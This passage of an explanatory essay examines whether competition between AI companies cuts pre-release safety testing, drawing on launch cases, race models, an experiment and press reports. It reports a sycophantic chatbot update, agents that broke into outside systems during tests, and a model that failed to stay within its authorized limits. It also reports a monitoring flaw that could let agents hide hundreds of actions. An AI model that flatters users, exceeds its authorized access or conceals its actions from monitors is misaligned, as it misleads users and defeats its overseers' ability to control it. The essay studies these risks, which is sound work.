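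OpenAI mentioned no rival or deadline in its account of the update. The company expected the update to be subtle and didn't plan to announce it, so it was probably not trying to draw attention away from a competitor. Competition may have influenced the update indirectly, because OpenAI trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a company competing for users has reason to please them. But this is speculation, and OpenAI could have made the same mistake without a competitor.

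OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behavioral problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' judgment. It also planned to have volunteers test some models before release and to describe the known limitations of each update.

### Can users find what testers miss?

Companies often reply that some faults appear only when the public uses a product. After Bing's first week, Microsoft wrote that improving it "can't be done solely in the lab." Google said of AI Overviews that there was nothing quite like having millions of people use the feature.

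Random tests can easily miss very rare faults. Google found a violation of its content policies in fewer than one in 7 million unique searches that produced an AI Overview. At a rate of one in 7 million, a random test of 10,000 searches would have only about a 1 in 700 chance of finding a violation, and Google would need about 21 million searches for a 95 percent chance. That rate leaves out many answers that were silly but broke no policy, and testers who deliberately look for faults should find them much sooner than random searches would.

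The argument is weaker for Bing. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such behavior would be "impossible to discover in the lab," but testers could have held long conversations themselves. If one long conversation in 50 went wrong, a team that held 150 would have had a 95 percent chance of seeing the fault. A public trial had apparently found it too, since Microsoft had the complaint from India, but the company either missed the report or didn't fix the problem.

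Releasing a product to test it works best when users can recognize its faults, the company can undo them quickly, and they do little harm in the meantime. Bing's rude replies fit this description fairly well. They upset some people, but those people could see that something was wrong, and Microsoft soon limited the conversations that caused them.

Sycophancy is harder for users to notice because people often enjoy agreement. OpenAI first tried the update on a small group, whose approval helped persuade it to go ahead. By then, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI could restore the old model within days, but it couldn't reverse decisions people had made on the chatbot's encouragement. Bard's advice on landing a plane is even less suitable for public testing, because a user might discover the mistake only by crashing.

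A company can also learn from a small release without exposing everyone. Suppose people have 100 million conversations a day with a chatbot, and an update causes a serious, recognizable fault in one of every 10,000. Releasing the update for 1 percent of conversations would produce about 100 faults a day, enough to reveal the problem if users reported them. A full release would produce 10,000 a day, but the developer would learn little more. The need to learn from real users is therefore a better reason for a gradual release than for an immediate full one.

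### How much was first place worth?

Schillace's email shows why Microsoft might have thought speed was worth the risk. He wrote that the first company to release a product wins in the long term just because it started first, and that its lead may be only a few weeks. If he was right, another month of testing could have lost Microsoft the market.

Google's later success casts doubt on this. It was late with Bard and embarrassed itself again with AI Overviews, but it said in May 2026 that the number of people regularly using its Gemini chatbot had more than doubled in a year to 900 million. An analyst in Prothom Alo's *In just one year, Google turns AI setbacks into dominance* calls investors short-sighted for having written the company off. Executives may therefore overestimate how much they lose by coming second, as the structural biologists in Hill and Stein's survey did. But Google could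 promote its chatbot through its already enormous search business, and a smaller company might not have recovered. Google might also have done worse if it had waited longer to release Bard.

Haste may also have caused trouble less often than these cases suggest. Like famous scientific errors, they drew attention because something went wrong, while launches that go well rarely prompt an investigation. Microsoft was releasing new AI products every week in the spring of 2023, and most of them attracted far less scrutiny than Bing. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, but it reported testers' doubts about only one. Overruling the testers in April would be a more understandable mistake if they had felt uneasy about all five updates and the other four had caused no trouble. OpenAI had much better reason to listen if they had objected only to the sycophantic update.

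## Does competition shorten the testing of AI models before release?

Faulty launches like the sycophantic GPT-4o update don't show whether companies generally test for less time when a rival is close. Press reports from 2024 and 2025 describe OpenAI cutting its safety tests from months to days. But in 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all slowed some of their work over safety concerns while still competing. Researchers' models of AI races can produce both outcomes, with developers either cutting safety work or slowing down for it.

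### A race that everyone can lose

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; a version appeared in *AI & Society* in 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of capability minus *s* wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s*; otherwise it causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

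A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI and 1 − *e* if a rival does, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity plays the same role as the gap in credit between first and second place in Hill and Stein's model of science. Teams' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and μ, so when μ is large, skill affects who wins more than cutting corners does.

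Suppose that *n* teams all choose safety level *s* and know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth *s* × *e*, because a rival would otherwise have built an equally safe AI. But the team would have won one race in *n* anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = μ/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, the teams choose total safety.

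The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 2, calculated from the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

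In these cases, a disaster is more likely when there are more teams, more enmity between them, or more knowledge of each other's capability. When all the teams know everyone's capability, the leader can take precautions only in proportion to its lead, so two closely matched teams give up nearly all of theirs. Sometimes, though, more teams make a disaster less likely. If μ is 5, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 3 percent with two teams but 1.3 percent with five. Only weak teams skimp on precautions in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others.

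The main difference from science is that a careless winner in AI can ruin the careful teams too. A crystallographer who publishes a rough structure lowers the value of her own paper, but her rival can still publish a good one. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, a team that expects its rivals to be careless has more reason to try to win, because a rival's victory would probably lead to disaster. The exception is a team that already considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. A team can improve its chances of winning only by being less careful itself.

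### Does it help to see what rivals are doing?

The result about knowledge depends on the assumption that the slightest lead decides the race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race that a team slightly behind can sometimes win. Competitors who learn one another's capabilities may compete less if they find they are far apart, or drastically reduce safety if they find they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that sharing this information makes the race safer than keeping it private, except when small leads nearly always decide who wins.

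Companies may also want to know whether a rival has stopped. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He said he thought so. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement."

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use that exchange to introduce a model of two companies that advance a technology until they decide to stop for good. The more advanced company determines the risk of disaster, so the risk lasts until both have stopped. A company whose rival had stopped would continue only while the percentage growth rate of its profits from further progress exceeded the rate at which disaster might strike. If each company can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where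 those rates are equal, because a company that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

If the news travels slowly, a company that stops first falls behind while the danger continues. Both may then race until there is a disaster, although each would prefer that they stop together. The same happens if each company thinks its rival is probably the kind that never stops. Hill and Stein's scientist doesn't face this problem, because her own work can be safe even if no one else stops.

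Competition can also make companies wait too long. In *AI Safety and Competition* (2026), Choi, Jeon and Menicucci consider two companies that can each launch a model now or test it privately and decide later. The first to launch wins a larger share of the market, but a launch also reveals to everyone whether the model is safe. If private tests are perfect, an early launch reveals nothing that testing wouldn't, and both companies would earn more by waiting, but both may still launch early for fear of losing the market. If private tests are poor and the two models are very similar, each company may hold back, hoping the other will launch first and discover the faults. The theory is therefore consistent with a company testing for longer because a rival is about to launch.

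### How large could the effect be?

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), the economists Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn model what happens as more companies join a race in which they divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In their model, when the same total is spread over more companies, they put more of it into speed. Above a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though they would expect success to leave them worse off.

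Gan (2026) quantifies a similar argument in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In Gan's model, three companies decide how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable, during a period that begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human experts in every field. If the companies race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. A common rule, chosen to give the three companies the best joint outcome, would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 4.1 percent. If they kept racing but each had to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, five times the assumed share, the chance would fall only to 53.6 percent.

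These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chooses how strongly companies respond to competition so that the model produces a race at that speed. If the period lasts less than about 13 months, no strength of competition makes the companies choose the level of research he assumes. But his model shows why extra safety work may not make up for a faster race, and why one company achieves much less by slowing down alone than all of them would under a common rule.

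### An AI race for small stakes

Evidence on how people behave in such races is scarce. Because there was too little data, *To regulate or not* (2019) used a mathematical model of AI developers who can move faster by ignoring safety. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han reported an experiment with 338 people recruited online.

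The participants played in pairs, each acting as a company developing a technology. In every round they chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and earned them more immediately. A race lasted nine rounds on average, and the player who had gone further won 100 points. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. This risk rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

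Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at a 90 percent maximum risk than at 60 percent, and that their attitudes to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. One reason may be that playing Unsafe occasionally could raise a player's expected score even at the highest risk. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays Safe, a player who chooses Unsafe once wins by half a step and has a 10 percent chance of a setback, so her expected score is about 99 points. If she also plays Safe every time, the two share the prize and she gets 59.

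Among participants who had just played Safe and were level in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 80 to 90 percent higher if their rival had just chosen it. People who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, but this result is less certain. It was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses, and among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimate was that those behind took fewer risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models competition between states, also gives a reason to doubt that those behind always take more risks. In the model, if the states are only moderately hostile, the one that is behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up.

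The experiment can't show that having a rival makes people less careful, because everyone had one. Tiokhin and Derex could make that comparison because some students played their guessing game alone. Setbacks in the AI game hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an unsafe AI may also harm other companies and the public. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that AI models later given the game adopted more extreme policies than people did, but this is weak evidence of how executives decide.

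### From six months to a few days

The evidence about real companies comes mostly from journalists' sources. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had fitted its safety tests of the original GPT-4o into one week. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* summarizes the report, which cited three people familiar with the matter. They said the safety team felt pressure to speed up a new procedure for testing catastrophic risks because OpenAI's leaders had already set a May launch date. A version of the article carried by the Sun Journal quotes one person as saying, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began.

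A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which assesses such risks, partly confirmed this account. The team member told the Post that the timing had been tight and that the company was "rethinking our whole way of doing it," according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the time for testing OpenAI's models had shortened further. Eight people told the newspaper that staff and outside groups had recently been given only days to assess models, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* adds that testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023, and links the change to competition with Google, Meta and xAI. OpenAI replied that it still gave priority to safety and pointed to its automated tools and its tests of nearly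 finished models.

These reports show most clearly that testers had less time, and several of them objected. The evidence that competition was the cause is weaker, because a launch date set by executives would shorten testing whether they chose it to beat Google or to suit their own marketing plans. The reports also don't establish that another month of testing would have revealed a dangerous fault, since the complaints are about how much time testers had.

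OpenAI also launched some products before it published the results of its safety tests. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* lists Deep Research, launched in February 2025, and GPT-4.1, launched that April. Developers normally report their tests in a system card released with the model. When the card is late, outsiders can't check the tests before the public starts using the model, but the company may still have finished them on time.

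The race was close between February 2024 and June 2026. Epoch AI (2026) counts 17 changes of lead in that period, about one every seven weeks, on its capabilities index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. At that rate, a company that tested a new leading model for six months, as OpenAI reportedly did with GPT-4, could expect the lead to change hands three or four times before it launched the model.

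But the count measures how close the competitors were, not how much their executives feared one another. Short tests could also cause frequent changes of lead, because companies that launch sooner can overtake one another more often. Even if testing time fell as rivalry grew, we couldn't tell how much of the fall was due to rivalry, because the tests and the models also changed over those years.

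### Safety rules that mention rivals

Two companies have safety policies that take competition into account. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the version adopted in April 2025, allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

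Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. When the lead changes about every seven weeks, a company will rarely stay that far ahead for long.

These clauses are better evidence about motives than anonymous complaints, because the companies published them. They resemble the strategy of players who start safely and then copy their rival's last move. Each company can argue that stopping alone would give the lead to a less careful developer. That fear can be reasonable in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But a clause that lets a company lower its safeguards doesn't show that it ever has, and neither clause specifies how long a test should last.

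### The pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' computer systems during tests. Both companies then slowed parts of their work. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August and more in September. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI had also delayed a model called Astra for fear that hackers would use it, and that Anthropic had stopped testing its own models on cybersecurity problems. In September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said his company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

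OpenAI may have given up the most by holding back a model. Reuters reported in September that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorized limits in internal tests. OpenAI did this while its competitors continued to release their models, which is hard to reconcile with the view that a company in a race will always launch.

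OpenAI has continued this approach since then. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, it says it now requires a safety review before a model can move from research to use by employees, and another before release. It trains its most advanced models without access to the live internet, and it acknowledges that the new requirements slow its releases.

Still, the pauses don't prove that rivalry is harmless. First, they followed public incidents, when carrying on would have risked lawsuits, regulation and more break-ins. A company may slow down when a danger is already in the news and still hurry when testers have only a vague suspicion. Some of the pauses also didn't add any testing. Anthropic, for example, stopped its cybersecurity tests because the tests had caused harm.

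Competition continued during the pauses. OpenAI and Anthropic both launched cheaper models on the same September day that OpenAI announced outside evaluators would start examining its models during training, according to World Journal's *OpenAI安全評估提前到訓練階段*, a Chinese-language article relaying a Bloomberg report. Anthropic's new model cost about 40 percent less to use than its predecessor, and OpenAI's cost 50 percent less.

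Ten days earlier, in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier," Amodei had proposed that companies let independent evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate how fast it moves, and that governments cooperate. Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the first, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. The race models would predict this, because a company can admit evaluators without falling behind. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed later that month, follows the same pattern. It commits them to safety controls and audits but, as Gan points out, sets no limit on speed.

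### Did haste cause the summer's incidents?

The most direct accusation of haste comes from California, which sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control, and alleged that the company's culture put "growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability." ITPro reports the claim in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, but no court has tested it yet.

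The independent nonprofits METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports the flaws but doesn't attribute them to a hurried schedule. OpenAI says it learned from the incidents not to rely only on sandboxes, the sealed-off computer systems in which it runs its tests. A company might neglect other protections because it was in a hurry, or because it trusted its sandbox too much.

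The terms of access make it hard for outsiders to settle this question. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks from July 21. They gave the company a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and OpenAI could remove sensitive details. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organizations for longer assessments. One of these, Apollo Research, will have a team of six inside the company for four months.

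That is about 17 times as much working time as METR and Redwood had combined. But Apollo will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers, so its four months aren't comparable with the days that testers had before launches in 2025. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

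Apollo's agreement also bars it from publishing what it learns in conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may, however, say that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Nearly everything the public knows about rushed testing came from employees who spoke to journalists, so the evaluators may hear from staff that a test was rushed and be unable to report it.

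### Why nobody has repeated the protein study

Hill and Stein could compare protein structures because the Protein Data Bank scores them all in the same way. AI testing has no common score. Companies choose many of their own tests, so a model may pass them all because it is safe or because the tests were easy. If testers report more faults than last year, they may have searched harder or the model may have been worse. The length of testing is easier to measure, but it is a poor substitute for a common score.

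Testing is also getting faster, so a newspaper report that it has fallen from months to days doesn't show whether it has become less thorough. Suppose a 26-week test in 2023 consisted of 20 weeks of running and scoring standard problems and 6 weeks in which experts looked for unexpected faults. If software now does the first part 20 times as fast and the experts need as long as before, an equally thorough test takes 7 weeks. A company that cut its tests to 1 week would have had to skip nearly all of the experts' work. A small update to a model that experts have already examined may also need less time than a new model does.

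No group of AI developers resembles the structural genomics groups, which did similar work to other laboratories but had less reason to race. Every company with a leading model competes with the others. Universities and nonprofit organizations also release models, but these are usually less capable and need different tests. There are also far fewer model launches than protein structures. A researcher would need about 100 launches under threat from a rival and 100 without such a threat to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap as large as the one Hill and Stein found between the two kinds of laboratory (0.4 standard deviations).

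### Records that would help

Companies could start by recording a few dates for each model: when they set the launch date, when testers first received a version close to the final one, when testing ended and when the model came out. They would also need to keep the original test plan, note what they dropped from it and why, and record how many hours experts spent on testing. An outside body could collect these records and publish them after a delay, so that rivals learn little from them.

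Researchers could then look at models that were already in testing when a competitor made a surprise launch. The launch can't have affected how hard those models were to test. If companies regularly finished their tests earlier than planned after such launches, and kept to their plans at other times, rivalry would be the likely cause. The researchers would have to include models that a company withdrew or delayed as well as those it released, or they would miss decisions like the one OpenAI made about GPT-6.1 Astra.

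Evaluators could run an experiment on older models to measure what shorter tests miss. They could randomly assign some teams one week with a model and others four weeks, then have the same experts judge the faults that each team reported. If the teams with four weeks found few additional serious faults, shorter tests would matter little, whatever the reason for them. If they found many, we would have a curve for AI models that shows how much each additional week of work improves quality. The economists had to assume such a curve for science.
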